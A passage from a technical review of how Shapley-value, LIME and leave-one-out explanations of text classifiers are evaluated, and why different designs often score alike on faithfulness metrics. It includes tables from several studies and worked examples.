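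HEDGE got the best scores in the table with a very simple ranking. It runs the classifier on each word alone and subtracts the highest probability of any other class from that of the predicted class. With two classes, this puts the words in the same order as their effects when added to an empty text. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each word from the complete text, and a Shapley value averages a word's effects over these two extremes and everything in between. On SST-2, HEDGE had a comprehensiveness of 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.462 for Shapley values. Averaging did not improve this score, although sampled Shapley values did better than leave-one-out on LOR. On IMDB, HEDGE was clearly ahead of both.

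The HEDGE paper concludes from LIME's low scores that LIME cannot fully explain BERT. This seems doubtful, because LIME had the best scores of any explanation method in Zhou and Shah's test on RoBERTa, a very similar model. Something in LIME's setup more likely caused the low scores.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, also got good results from LIME on BERT. They compared LIME with Shapley values, four methods based on attention or gradients, and rankings from GPT-4. On 20 Newsgroups, Shapley values did far better than the other methods.

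| Ranking (BERT, 20 Newsgroups) | LOR | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −5.97 | 0.887 | −0.057 |
| LIME | −3.51 | 0.688 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4 | −3.27 | 0.585 | 0.307 |
| Best attention or gradient method | −2.23 | 0.435 | 0.419 |

Shapley values had a similar lead over LIME on RoBERTa, with a comprehensiveness of 0.839 compared with 0.572. They also did best on SST-2, but their scores were similar to LIME's on SNIPS, a dataset of short requests to a voice assistant.

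LOR scores, including the −5.97, also mean little outside their own experiment. Lu later scored ordinary Shapley values with random replacement on 20 Newsgroups, using a BERT model with the same accuracy of 74.48%, and got −2.50 when removing 20% of the words. Lu's posts averaged 143 words, whereas Lu and Ma had chosen posts that averaged 24 words and removed a fixed number of words.

### Lu's comparison of four designs

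Lu compared random and conditional replacement, each with and without reweighting by the uncertainty of the replacement words. All four designs used a form of permutation sampling, the same classifiers and the same texts, so their scores are much easier to compare than those of whole methods. The texts came from five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Texts explained | Average words | BERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
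|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 1,000 | 19 | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| Yelp-2 | Sentiment of business reviews | 2 | 200 | 32 | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 1,000 | 21 | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| SNIPS | Intent of a spoken request | 7 | 700 | 9 | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of a forum post | 20 | 300 | 143 | 74.5% | 73.4% |

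In the main experiment, Lu used 1,000 samples per word and removed 10% to 50% of the words. On BERT, reweighted random replacement performed best overall, and each reweighted design did better than its ordinary version on all five datasets. Random replacement did better than conditional replacement on SST-2, SNLI and Yelp-2. Lu presented these results as graphs.

Exact figures are available from a smaller robustness test on three of the datasets. Lu ran each design five times with 100 samples per word and removed the top 20% of words by replacing them with padding. The probability ratio in the table, *e* to the power of LOR, is the geometric mean of the predicted class's probability after removal divided by its probability before.

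| Dataset | Design | LOR | Probability ratio | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Random | −2.63 ± 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.388 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.001 |
| SST-2 | Conditional | −2.26 ± 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
| SST-2 | Reweighted random | −3.92 ± 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.553 ± 0.007 | −0.009 ± 0.001 |
| SST-2 | Reweighted conditional | −3.19 ± 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.464 ± 0.007 | 0.001 ± 0.003 |
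| SNIPS | Random | −1.19 ± 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| SNIPS | Conditional | −1.13 ± 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.232 ± 0.007 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| SNIPS | Reweighted random | −1.70 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.332 ± 0.007 | −0.002 ± 0.002 |
| SNIPS | Reweighted conditional | −1.58 ± 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.310 ± 0.006 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Random | −2.50 ± 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.471 ± 0.006 | −0.026 ± 0.005 |
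| 20 Newsgroups | Conditional | −2.70 ± 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.530 ± 0.018 | −0.019 ± 0.008 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Reweighted random | −4.10 ± 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.701 ± 0.012 | −0.057 ± 0.003 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Reweighted conditional | −3.25 ± 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.595 ± 0.015 | −0.036 ± 0.005 |

The differences in comprehensiveness make it easier to see which designs tie:

| Comparison | SST-2 | SNIPS | 20 Newsgroups |
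|---|---|---|---|
| Random minus conditional | 0.037 | 0.011 | −0.060 |
| Reweighted random minus reweighted conditional | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| Gain from reweighting random | 0.165 | 0.088 | 0.231 |
| Gain from reweighting conditional | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.065 |

Random and conditional replacement tie on SNIPS, where their difference of 0.011 is about as large as its expected run-to-run variation of 0.010. None of the other differences is that small. Random replacement leads on SST-2 and conditional replacement leads on 20 Newsgroups, each by about three times the expected variation. The two reweighted designs are close on SNIPS, with random replacement slightly ahead.

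No replacement rule was consistently better in these results. On 20 Newsgroups, conditional replacement was ahead without reweighting but well behind with it. Reweighting made a larger difference than the choice of replacement rule in every case except conditional replacement on 20 Newsgroups, where the two effects were about equal.

The ± figures cover only the randomness of the estimates. All five runs explained the same texts, so the figures don't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of texts. This matters most for 20 Newsgroups, where the sample was only 300 posts.

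### How many predictions collapsed

For random replacement on SST-2, a probability ratio of 0.07 alongside a comprehensiveness of only 0.39 suggests that the predicted probability fell sharply for a minority of reviews and barely changed for most. A simplified model extends this inference to all four designs. In the model, every review starts with a probability near 1, and removing the top words either multiplies that probability by a tiny fixed factor or leaves it unchanged. The two scores then determine both the factor and the share of reviews affected.

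| Design (SST-2) | Share of reviews that collapse | What the probability is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39% | 0.0012 |
| Conditional | 35% | 0.0016 |
| Reweighted random | 55% | 0.0008 |
| Reweighted conditional | 46% | 0.0010 |

Real probabilities won't split so cleanly, but the model gives a sense of scale. The designs differ mostly in how many predictions they overturn, since the probability of an overturned prediction falls by about the same amount under each design. Random replacement's lead over conditional replacement on SST-2 amounts to about 37 reviews out of 1,000. On SNIPS, the difference is about eight requests out of 700.

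Sufficiency separates the designs less well than comprehensiveness does. On SNIPS, all four sufficiency scores are between −0.002 and 0.006. The top 20% of a nine-word request is about two words, and those two words alone give the predicted class nearly the same average probability as the whole request, whichever design is used to pick them. On SST-2, random and reweighted conditional replacement have almost the same sufficiency (0.002 and 0.001), although their comprehensiveness differs by 0.075. On 20 Newsgroups, random replacement has slightly better sufficiency than conditional replacement but clearly worse comprehensiveness.

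### Changing the classifier or the language model

Lu found that the two reweighted designs performed comparably on SST-2 and SNIPS with RoBERTa. With BERT, reweighted random replacement did clearly better on SST-2. Both comparisons used the same texts, designs and scores, so the tie on RoBERTa depends on the classifier as well as the designs. Reweighting also helped on RoBERTa.

In another experiment, Lu changed the language model that supplies the words for conditional replacement. A general model may produce text that looks nothing like the dataset, so Lu pretrained BERT further on the five datasets and used this version instead. At *k* = 20%, this improved conditional replacement on all five, with and without reweighting.

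Some of conditional replacement's deficit on SST-2 must therefore have come from the language model. Any result for "conditional replacement" applies to the rule as carried out by a particular model. Even the adapted model was far from perfect and could continue "most new movies have" with "gone the back".

### Other comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested Shapley designs that never run the classifier on altered text. For their value functions, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's logit, which measures how much the logit changes when that weight changes slightly. They set negative gradients to zero and averaged the products over all layers. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

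In their most successful design, a coalition's value is the sum of these products over its tokens, using the attention from BERT's opening marker to each token. A given token adds the same amount to any coalition, so its Shapley value is its own product. The table compares this design with ordinary SHAP and, for SST-2 texts of up to 15 tokens, with exact Shapley values that use a mask token for absent words.

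| Comprehensiveness on BERT | SST-2, short texts | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.215 | – | – | – |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| Attention-based Shapley values | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Random ranking | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

These numbers are lower than Lu's partly because of the averaging rule. Eggen and colleagues removed 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and divided the total fall by five, so the highest possible score is 0.6. A score of 0.215 corresponds to an average fall of 0.36 over the three nonzero percentages.

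On the short texts, all three designs tie, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.02. The tie between SHAP and the exact values suggests that approximation did SHAP little harm on these texts. The tie with the attention-based design is harder to interpret, because that design uses attention and gradients on the original text alone, while the other two use the classifier's outputs on altered texts.

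The results differ on the longer texts. On IMDB reviews, the attention-based design has much better comprehensiveness, but SHAP has better sufficiency (0.179 against 0.208). On AG News, a collection of news articles, SHAP does better on both measures. The test may have put SHAP at a disadvantage because Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute value, which mixes words that support the predicted class with words that oppose it. The attention-based values are never negative, so this rule doesn't affect them.

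Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters to answer with a particular token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They therefore knew in advance that a good explanation of that answer should credit the trigger word. On the version of the model that followed the trigger rule most reliably, leave-one-out scored a perfect 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367 and KernelSHAP 0.135.

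Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores of KernelSHAP and LIME to their use of a linear approximation of a nonlinear model. This can only partly explain KernelSHAP's scores, because KernelSHAP returns exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every coalition. Its errors arise when it samples too few coalitions. In their tests on small hand-built networks with ten inputs, KernelSHAP had no measurable error on a weighted sum, but on a network that computed the logical AND of its inputs, its mean squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.010 for sampled Shapley values.

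*SyntaxShap* (2024) compares Shapley methods on text generation instead of classification, using sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. On both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two syntax-aware variants were more faithful than LIME and SHAP's standard method for text. On Mistral, they also beat leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values. Changing how tokens were removed during the evaluation had little effect on the results. Delaunay's 2026 comparison of KernelSHAP on two output scales produced near-ties.

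### Agreement with human rankings

Several of these papers also measured plausibility by comparing the explanations with rankings from people or GPT-4. Lu had a language-processing researcher and GPT-4 each rank the words of 83 SST-2 reviews and 86 SNIPS requests by their contribution to BERT's predicted label. The table shows the average rank correlation between each design's ranking and the researcher's.

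| Design | SST-2, BERT | SNIPS, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | SNIPS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.129 |
| Conditional | 0.115 | 0.165 | 0.173 | −0.001 |
| Reweighted random | 0.229 | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Reweighted conditional | 0.182 | 0.095 | 0.137 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4 | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.772 | 0.830 |

The researcher and GPT-4 largely agreed with each other, but neither agreed much with any Shapley design. No design was consistently closest to the human ranking. Small differences in this table mean little. If the reviews had about seven words each, as the SST-2 texts in Lu and Ma did, the average correlation of 83 random rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.045.

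Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions to GPT-4. For film reviews, the prompt specified an order "from the most positive to neutral to the most negative". With a negative review, GPT-4 could have put the most favourable words first instead of those that supported the negative label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were also low on SNIPS, where Lu and Ma's version of the prompt refers to the predicted intent and doesn't have this ambiguity.

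Rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to unimportant words. In one of Lu's examples, BERT labels "most new movies have a bright sheen" positive:

| Ranking | Order of the words | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4 | bright, sheen, most, new, movies, have, a | 1 |
| Random, with or without reweighting | bright, sheen, have, new, a, movies, most | 0.46 |
| Conditional | bright, movies, new, most, have, sheen, a | 0.50 |
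| Reweighted conditional | bright, movies, new, most, sheen, have, a | 0.64 |

Random replacement gives the same two most important words as the researcher, but it has the lowest correlation because of how it ranks words like "have" and "most". Conditional replacement ranks "sheen" second to last and still has a higher correlation.

Comparing only the top words avoids this problem. Lu found an overlap of 45% to 65% between the human top-*k* sets and those of the Shapley designs when *k* was small. This is above chance, since two random rankings would share about 20% of their top fifth. Lu and Ma report that Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on SST-2 and SNIPS, and conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. But their texts for BERT averaged only 7.4 words, and two random sets of four words from a text that short would overlap by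 about 54%, so the 60% figure is weak support for their conclusion.

The HEDGE paper tested plausibility differently, by having nine annotators guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews from only the highest-scoring word or phrase in each explanation. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 82% with leave-one-out, 78% with sampled Shapley values and 56% with KernelSHAP. When HEDGE explained BERT, they were right only 75% of the time, although BERT was the more accurate classifier. A model that relies on less obvious words would produce this result even if its explanations were perfectly faithful.

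Agreement with people did not guarantee a high faithfulness score either. Lu scored the human and GPT-4 rankings the same way as the four designs, and these rankings did no better than the designs. On 20 Newsgroups, however, GPT-4's rankings had higher comprehensiveness than all four attention and gradient methods that Lu and Ma tested, even though GPT-4 had seen only the posts and their topics, not the classifier. A ranking can therefore score fairly well by picking words typical of the topic, if the classifier also relies on such words.

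## Why different Shapley designs can score alike

The only part of an explanation that affects LOR, comprehensiveness and sufficiency is its top-*k* set. The evaluator removes those words or keeps only them, so their order and the size of their Shapley values don't affect the result. Two designs with the same top-*k* set therefore get the same score.

### Only the top-*k* set counts

In Lu's example "most new movies have a bright sheen", all four designs rank "bright" first but differ on the second word ("sheen" with random replacement, "movies" with conditional replacement). The table shows what remains of the review if the evaluator deletes each design's top words.

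| Words removed | Random, with or without reweighting | Conditional | Reweighted conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | most new movies have a sheen | most new movies have a sheen | most new movies have a sheen |
| 2 | most new movies have a | most new have a sheen | most new have a sheen |
| 3 | most new movies a | most have a sheen | most have a sheen |
| 4 | most movies a | have a sheen | have a sheen |
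| 5 | most movies | a sheen | have a |
| 6 | most | a | a |

When the evaluator removes one word, BERT receives the same text under all four designs, so they tie. The two conditional designs differ only when the evaluator removes five words. Lu removed at most half of the words, which is 3.5 here, so this review cannot separate those two designs. Twenty percent of the words is 1.4, so at that level all four designs tie if the program rounds down to one, but not if it rounds up to two.

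Averaging over several values of *k* makes the score depend on more of the ranking. The average used by DeYoung and colleagues still doesn't depend on the order of tokens between one cut-off and the next, although they describe it as a score for an ordering of the tokens. In a 20-word text, their five percentages remove one, one, two, four and ten words if the program rounds up. Reordering words within places 3 to 4, 5 to 10 or 11 to 20 then leaves the score unchanged, so each ranking has the same score as over five billion others.

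In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) give a similar example, in which two methods pick "like" and "movie" as the top two words but score and order them differently. They propose "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores themselves. A classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, and soft comprehensiveness randomly sets some of these numbers to zero, removing a larger share for more important tokens.

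To test the idea, they compared real explanations from attention and gradient methods with random ones, and counted how often each metric gave the real one the better score. Comprehensiveness did so in 39% of cases and its soft version in 53%, while sufficiency did so in 35% and its soft version in 46%. Chance would give 50%, so even the soft versions were poor at this. The results below 50% may partly be due to ties, which the formula appears to count as failures.

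Soft scoring would not separate all Shapley designs either. In "slow confusing film", dividing each value by the largest one gives "slow" 0.38 on the probability scale and 0.37 on the log-odds scale, so soft scoring would treat the two designs almost the same. It also requires importance scores between 0 and 1, but Shapley values can be negative, so the evaluator would have to choose how to convert them.

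### When the weighting of coalitions makes no difference

Different designs can also produce the same ranking, or even the same values. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, write the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out as a single formula. Their players are training examples, but the formula works equally well for words:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

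The weight *w* of a coalition is never negative and depends only on how many words it contains. The weights of all the coalitions add up to 1. (Diehl and Wilson define one weight per coalition size and say these add up to 1, but their weights for the Shapley and Banzhaf values add up to 1 over all coalitions instead.) In a three-word text, coalitions of zero, one and two words have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for the Shapley value, 1/4 each for the Banzhaf value, and 0, 0 and 1 for leave-one-out.

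Now suppose that each word adds a fixed amount to the output whatever the context, so that

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}a_j.$$

Adding word *i* to any coalition then changes the output by *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the bracket in the formula is always *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. Since the weights add up to 1, ψ<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. Every weighting, including leave-one-out, gives the same values. There is also no sampling noise, because a single random order of the words gives the exact answer.

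Part of the argument still applies to real classifiers, which are not additive. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. In "slow confusing film", "slow" adds between 0.05 and 0.20 to the probability, depending on the context, and "confusing" adds between 0.25 and 0.40. These ranges do not overlap, so every weighting ranks "confusing" above "slow". If most reviews have a few words that stand out this clearly, Shapley values, leave-one-out and scoring each word alone will often pick the same top words. This may be why the three methods had such similar comprehensiveness on SST-2 in the HEDGE paper.

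Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report an exact case of such agreement in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of SST-2 reviews from features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from GPT-2's internal activity. For a linear classifier, SHAP and two gradient methods gave identical values, because all three reduce to a feature's weight times its distance from the average. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly treat this as a check on their code rather than a finding that the methods agree.

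The additive result assumes that the removal rule and the output scale stay the same, because changing either one changes the game. Two different games can still have the same Shapley values, as one of Lu's examples shows. A model adds two inputs that are always equal in the data, being 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the value functions are:

| Kept inputs | Random replacement | Conditional replacement |
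|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Both rules give each input a Shapley value of 0.5. The inputs are interchangeable and the total effect is 1 in each game, so symmetry and efficiency require this value. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the rules. Each input gets 0.5 with random replacement and 0 with conditional replacement.

### When one word beats another in every context

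A weaker condition is enough to fix the order of two words. Suppose that, whatever other words are present, the output is at least as high with word *a* as it would be with word *b* in its place:

$$v(S\cup\{a\})\ge v(S\cup\{b\})\quad\text{for every }S\subseteq N\setminus\{a,b\}.$$

In *Desirability and social rankings*, Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024) call this the desirability relation. It comes from the study of voting, where one party is at least as desirable as another if it can replace the other in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins.

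To see what it implies for Shapley values, subtract the formula for *b* from the formula for *a*. Each context *S* appears twice in each formula, once with the other word absent and once with it present. The terms *v*(*S*) and *v*(*S* ∪ {*a*, *b*}) cancel, leaving

$$\psi_a-\psi_b=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{a,b\}}\bigl(w_{|S|}+w_{|S|+1}\bigr)\bigl[v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})\bigr].$$

No weight is negative, and by assumption no bracket is either, so word *a* ranks at least as high as *b* under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. For the Shapley value, the combined weights in this sum add up to 1, so the gap between two words' values is the average effect of swapping one word for the other.

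The result also holds when the output scale changes. An increasing function, such as the conversion from probability to log-odds, never reverses the order of two outputs. So if *a* beats *b* in every context on one scale, it also does on the other, and every Shapley value on either scale ranks *a* at least as high as *b*.

An exception is a design that averages the log-odds of several replacements instead of their probabilities. If two replacements give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99 when *a* is present, and 0.80 both times when *b* is present, then *b* has the higher mean probability but *a* has the higher mean log-odds (2.30 against 1.39).

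The result does not apply when the removal rule changes. One word may contribute more than another in every context when the design deletes absent words, but not when a language model replaces them.

For a short text, we can count how often the condition holds. A 14-word text has 4,096 contexts for each pair of words, and computing exact Shapley values already provides the outputs needed to check them. If *a* wins in all 4,096, changing the weighting or the scale can't put *b* above it. Aleandri and colleagues also analyse a rule that ranks one player above another if it wins in more contexts. They point out that this majority rule can produce cycles, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, so it can't always replace a score for each word.

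### How changing the scale can reverse a ranking

If adding *a* gives a higher output than adding *b* in some contexts but a lower one in others, the order of their Shapley values can depend on the output scale. Here is an example with three words. Only the rows with exactly one of *a* and *b* affect the gap between their Shapley values.

| Words kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −2.20 |
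| *a* | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| *b* | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| *c* | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| *a* and *b* | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| *a* and *c* | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| *b* and *c* | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| All three | 0.995 | 5.29 |

Without *c*, word *b* is ahead by 0.10 in probability. With *c*, word *a* is ahead by 0.04. The Shapley value gives the two contexts equal weight, so *b* ranks higher by 0.03 on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, *b* is ahead by 0.41 without *c* and *a* is ahead by 1.65 with it, so *a* ranks higher by 0.62. The Shapley values for *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.330, 0.360 and 0.205 in probability, and 2.81, 2.19 and 2.49 in log-odds.

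When the top-*k* set holds one word, that word is *b* under the probability design and *a* under the log-odds design. Removing *b* leaves a probability of 0.99 and removing *a* leaves 0.95, so the log-odds design has the better comprehensiveness, 0.045 against 0.005. The probability design has the better sufficiency, because *b* alone gives 0.60 and *a* alone gives 0.50. Although the two designs rank different words first, their comprehensiveness differs by only 0.04.

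### Delaunay's comparison of output scales

Delaunay's November 2026 study is close to a controlled experiment on output scale. It computed KernelSHAP on the probability and log-odds scales for the same 100 texts: 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 40 invented notes about emergency patients. Both versions deleted the words absent from a coalition, and both used the same 512 coalitions and model outputs. A difference between their scores therefore can't come from differences in sampling.

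The differences in comprehensiveness on the six decision models were non-significant, ranging from 0.001 to 0.014. The probability version led on all six, which suggests a real but very small advantage on this measure, but the six comparisons used the same texts, so they are not independent tests. The desirability result would predict a near-tie if the most important words usually beat the others in every context.

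The largest of these gaps was on Tev1-0.8B, the smallest of the Qwen-based models. Each text came with a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question, and breaking this gap down by task shows that part of the tie comes from averaging.

| Texts and question | Probability version | Log-odds version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, multiple-choice | 0.658 | 0.664 | +0.006 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.563 | 0.497 | −0.066 |
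| Patient notes, multiple-choice | 0.453 | 0.446 | −0.007 |
| Patient notes, yes/no | 0.422 | 0.445 | +0.023 |
| All | 0.541 | 0.527 | −0.014 |

The log-odds version does clearly worse on the e-SNLI yes/no questions and somewhat better on those about patients, so the two differences partly cancel in the overall average. Delaunay attributes the worse e-SNLI result to empty coalitions with probabilities close to zero, whose extreme log-odds strongly influence the regression. Differences can also cancel within a single task if each design does better on different texts.

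One of the patient notes shows how saturation hides a disagreement. It describes sudden facial droop and slurred speech, along with irrelevant details such as reading glasses, and ends by saying that the patient "arrived by ambulance at a relative's insistence". A larger model, Tev1-4B, gives a probability of 0.987 that the patient needs immediate care. The two versions rank the words as follows:

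| Rank | Probability version | Log-odds version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slurred | droop |
| 2 | ambulance | slurred |
| 3 | sudden | sudden |
| 4 | emergency | ambulance |
| 5 | droop | emergency |

The log-odds version ranks three stroke symptoms first. The probability version ranks "ambulance" second, although it comes from a sentence Delaunay planted as a distraction. But removing any one word changes the probability by less than 0.01, because the other symptoms are enough for the prediction. The two versions must therefore score nearly the same at *k* = 1. At *k* = 5 (10% of this 44-word note, rounded up), they remove the same five words and tie exactly.

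Saturation can also cause a tie once the predicted probability is near zero. If removing one design's top words lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.02 and removing another's lowers it to 0.01, their comprehensiveness differs by only 0.01. Removing more words can hardly separate them, because the probability can fall by at most another 0.02.

### Decisive words, short texts and noise

Delaunay also ran tests with known answers by planting rules in the questions. One such rule might be to classify a patient as needing immediate care if the note mentions the code word "saffron". The note would describe something minor, such as sunburn, but contain the code word. Delaunay explained only cases in which the model followed the rule. For a case with n trigger words, such as "saffron", precision was the share of the n top-ranked words that were triggers.

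| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Probability version | Log-odds version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Either of two triggers (OR) | 0.640 | 0.744 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Any of three triggers (OR) | 0.663 | 0.494 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Both of two triggers (AND) | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

When a text has one trigger word, all four methods find it almost every time. Their comprehensiveness is between 0.827 and 0.829, compared with 0.225 for a random ranking. The methods choose coalitions very differently, but this has no effect when a single word determines the answer. Almost any reasonable methods will therefore tie on a dataset full of such texts.

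The methods do not always tie, as the OR rules show. Leave-one-out often misses redundant triggers. With two such triggers, its comprehensiveness is 0.512, compared with 0.742 and 0.741 for the two Shapley versions.

Text length also matters. Lu's SNIPS requests average nine words, so the top 20% is about two words, and there are only 36 possible pairs. If two designs agree on the top word, random choices for the other would match one time in eight. Lu's 20 Newsgroups posts average 143 words, and there are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to choose the top 29. This may help explain why random and conditional replacement tied on SNIPS but not on 20 Newsgroups. Length can't be the whole reason, though, because the intent of a request like "play some jazz" often depends on one or two words.

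Sampling noise can also bring scores together, by pulling both towards the score of a random ranking.

### What a tie can hide

Designs that score alike on individual words can still differ in what they reveal about how the words work together. For example, two classifiers could each have two trigger words, with one following an OR rule and the other an AND rule.

| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
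| Probability with neither word | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability with only the first | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Probability with only the second | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Probability with both | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fall in probability when one word is removed | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The words are interchangeable under each rule, so each gets half of the total effect of 0.96. Switching to log-odds doesn't distinguish the rules either, since each word gets 3.89 under both. Yet deleting one word would change the decision of only one of the two classifiers, so these scores can't show someone whether a deletion would matter.

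Comprehensiveness at *k* = 1 is 0.01 for the OR rule and 0.96 for the AND rule, although the two explanations are identical and both give the correct Shapley values. At *k* = 2 it is 0.96 for both. A low score for removing one word may therefore reflect redundancy in the classifier rather than a bad explanation.

A pairwise interaction score can distinguish the rules. The score is the output for both words, minus the outputs for each word alone, plus the output for neither. It is −0.94 for the OR rule and 0.96 for the AND rule. A negative score means that the words are redundant, and a positive one means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In longer texts, the Shapley interaction index averages this score over the possible contexts.

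Delaunay computed the index for every pair among the five top-ranked words, which takes 32 model calls per text, and used the same five words for both output scales. The table shows how often each scale recovered the planted rule, meaning both the right words and the right type of rule.

| Planted rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word OR | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| Three-word OR | 0.825 | 0.963 |
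| Two-word AND | 1.000 | 0.911 |

The differences between the log-odds and probability scales are statistically significant, even though the two tied at finding individual triggers. Log-odds work better for OR rules, where probabilities cluster near 1. In the two-word case, both scales nearly always detected the redundancy, but the probability scale more often failed to distinguish the true pair from other word pairs. For AND rules, most coalitions have probabilities close to 0, where Delaunay thinks limiting extreme log-odds adds noise.

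This does not make one scale better in general, and even the advantage on OR rules may depend on the model. Delaunay found no advantage for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model that answered with a single token, although its outputs were just as saturated. For a known pair of words, the interaction between them in an otherwise empty text had the right sign in 98% to 100% of cases. Measuring this takes only four model calls, so a user can identify the type of rule first and then choose the scale.

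Another experiment tested whether the missing information matters to someone trying to predict the classifier. Delaunay gave four language models a note and an explanation, but not the planted rule, and asked them to predict Tev1-0.8B's decision. In ten of the 55 cases, an AND rule applied but only one of its two triggers was present. Gemma4-31B was right 80% of the time both without an explanation and with log-odds Shapley values, and it got all ten AND cases wrong in both conditions.

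When the explanation also stated whether pairs of words were redundant or depended on each other, Gemma4-31B's accuracy rose to 98%, and it got all ten AND cases right. With this information, probability and log-odds values did equally well. Nimble-9B improved from 75% without an explanation to as much as 96%, but the other two models improved by two percentage points or less. Information about how words combine therefore helped more than changing the scale, at least for the models that could use it.

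### Two ways to interpret a tie

Designs may score alike because they rank the same words as important, or because the test is too coarse to detect the differences between their rankings. The score alone can't show which is true, but comparing the top-*k* sets can, without further model calls.

Two designs can score alike because they have the same top-*k* set for most texts, so the test removes the same words. If their sets often differ but the scores remain close, the test may be too coarse, or different sets of words may matter equally to the classifier. The score gap should then be recomputed on only the texts where the sets differ. For example, an average gap of 0.01 over 700 texts becomes 0.05 if the designs choose the same words for 560 of them, because the other 140 produce the entire difference.

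The case for real agreement is stronger if:

- both designs find planted words in texts where the right answer is known
- the same score clearly separates other methods on the same texts
- the gap stays small across tasks, values of *k* and larger numbers of model calls
- the confidence interval around the gap is narrow, since a difference that is not significant may still be large.

Two designs may tie because the test is coarse. One sign of this is that the score can't separate either design's ranking from a random one, or from a copy of that ranking with some of the top words shuffled out. Another is that the tie disappears when the evaluator looks at single tasks or at pairs of words.

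Delaunay's results support each interpretation on a different question. On the planted OR rules, Shapley values on the two output scales identified the same triggers, and comprehensiveness clearly distinguished both from leave-one-out, so the tie reflects real agreement about individual words. That agreement doesn't extend to how the words combine. The evidence on ordinary texts is more mixed, because the overall average hides differences between tasks.

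The tie between random and conditional replacement on SNIPS is harder to judge. Reweighting raised comprehensiveness by about 0.08 on the same requests, so the score could detect some changes in the ranking. This is some evidence that the two designs tied because they rank words similarly. The overlap between their top words would show whether they do, but Lu compared each design's top words only with a human ranking.

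Even real agreement between designs does not show that they are faithful, because they may share a mistake. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this with a small neural network that predicted sentiment from 116 of the GPT-2 features. The rankings from SHAP and the two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

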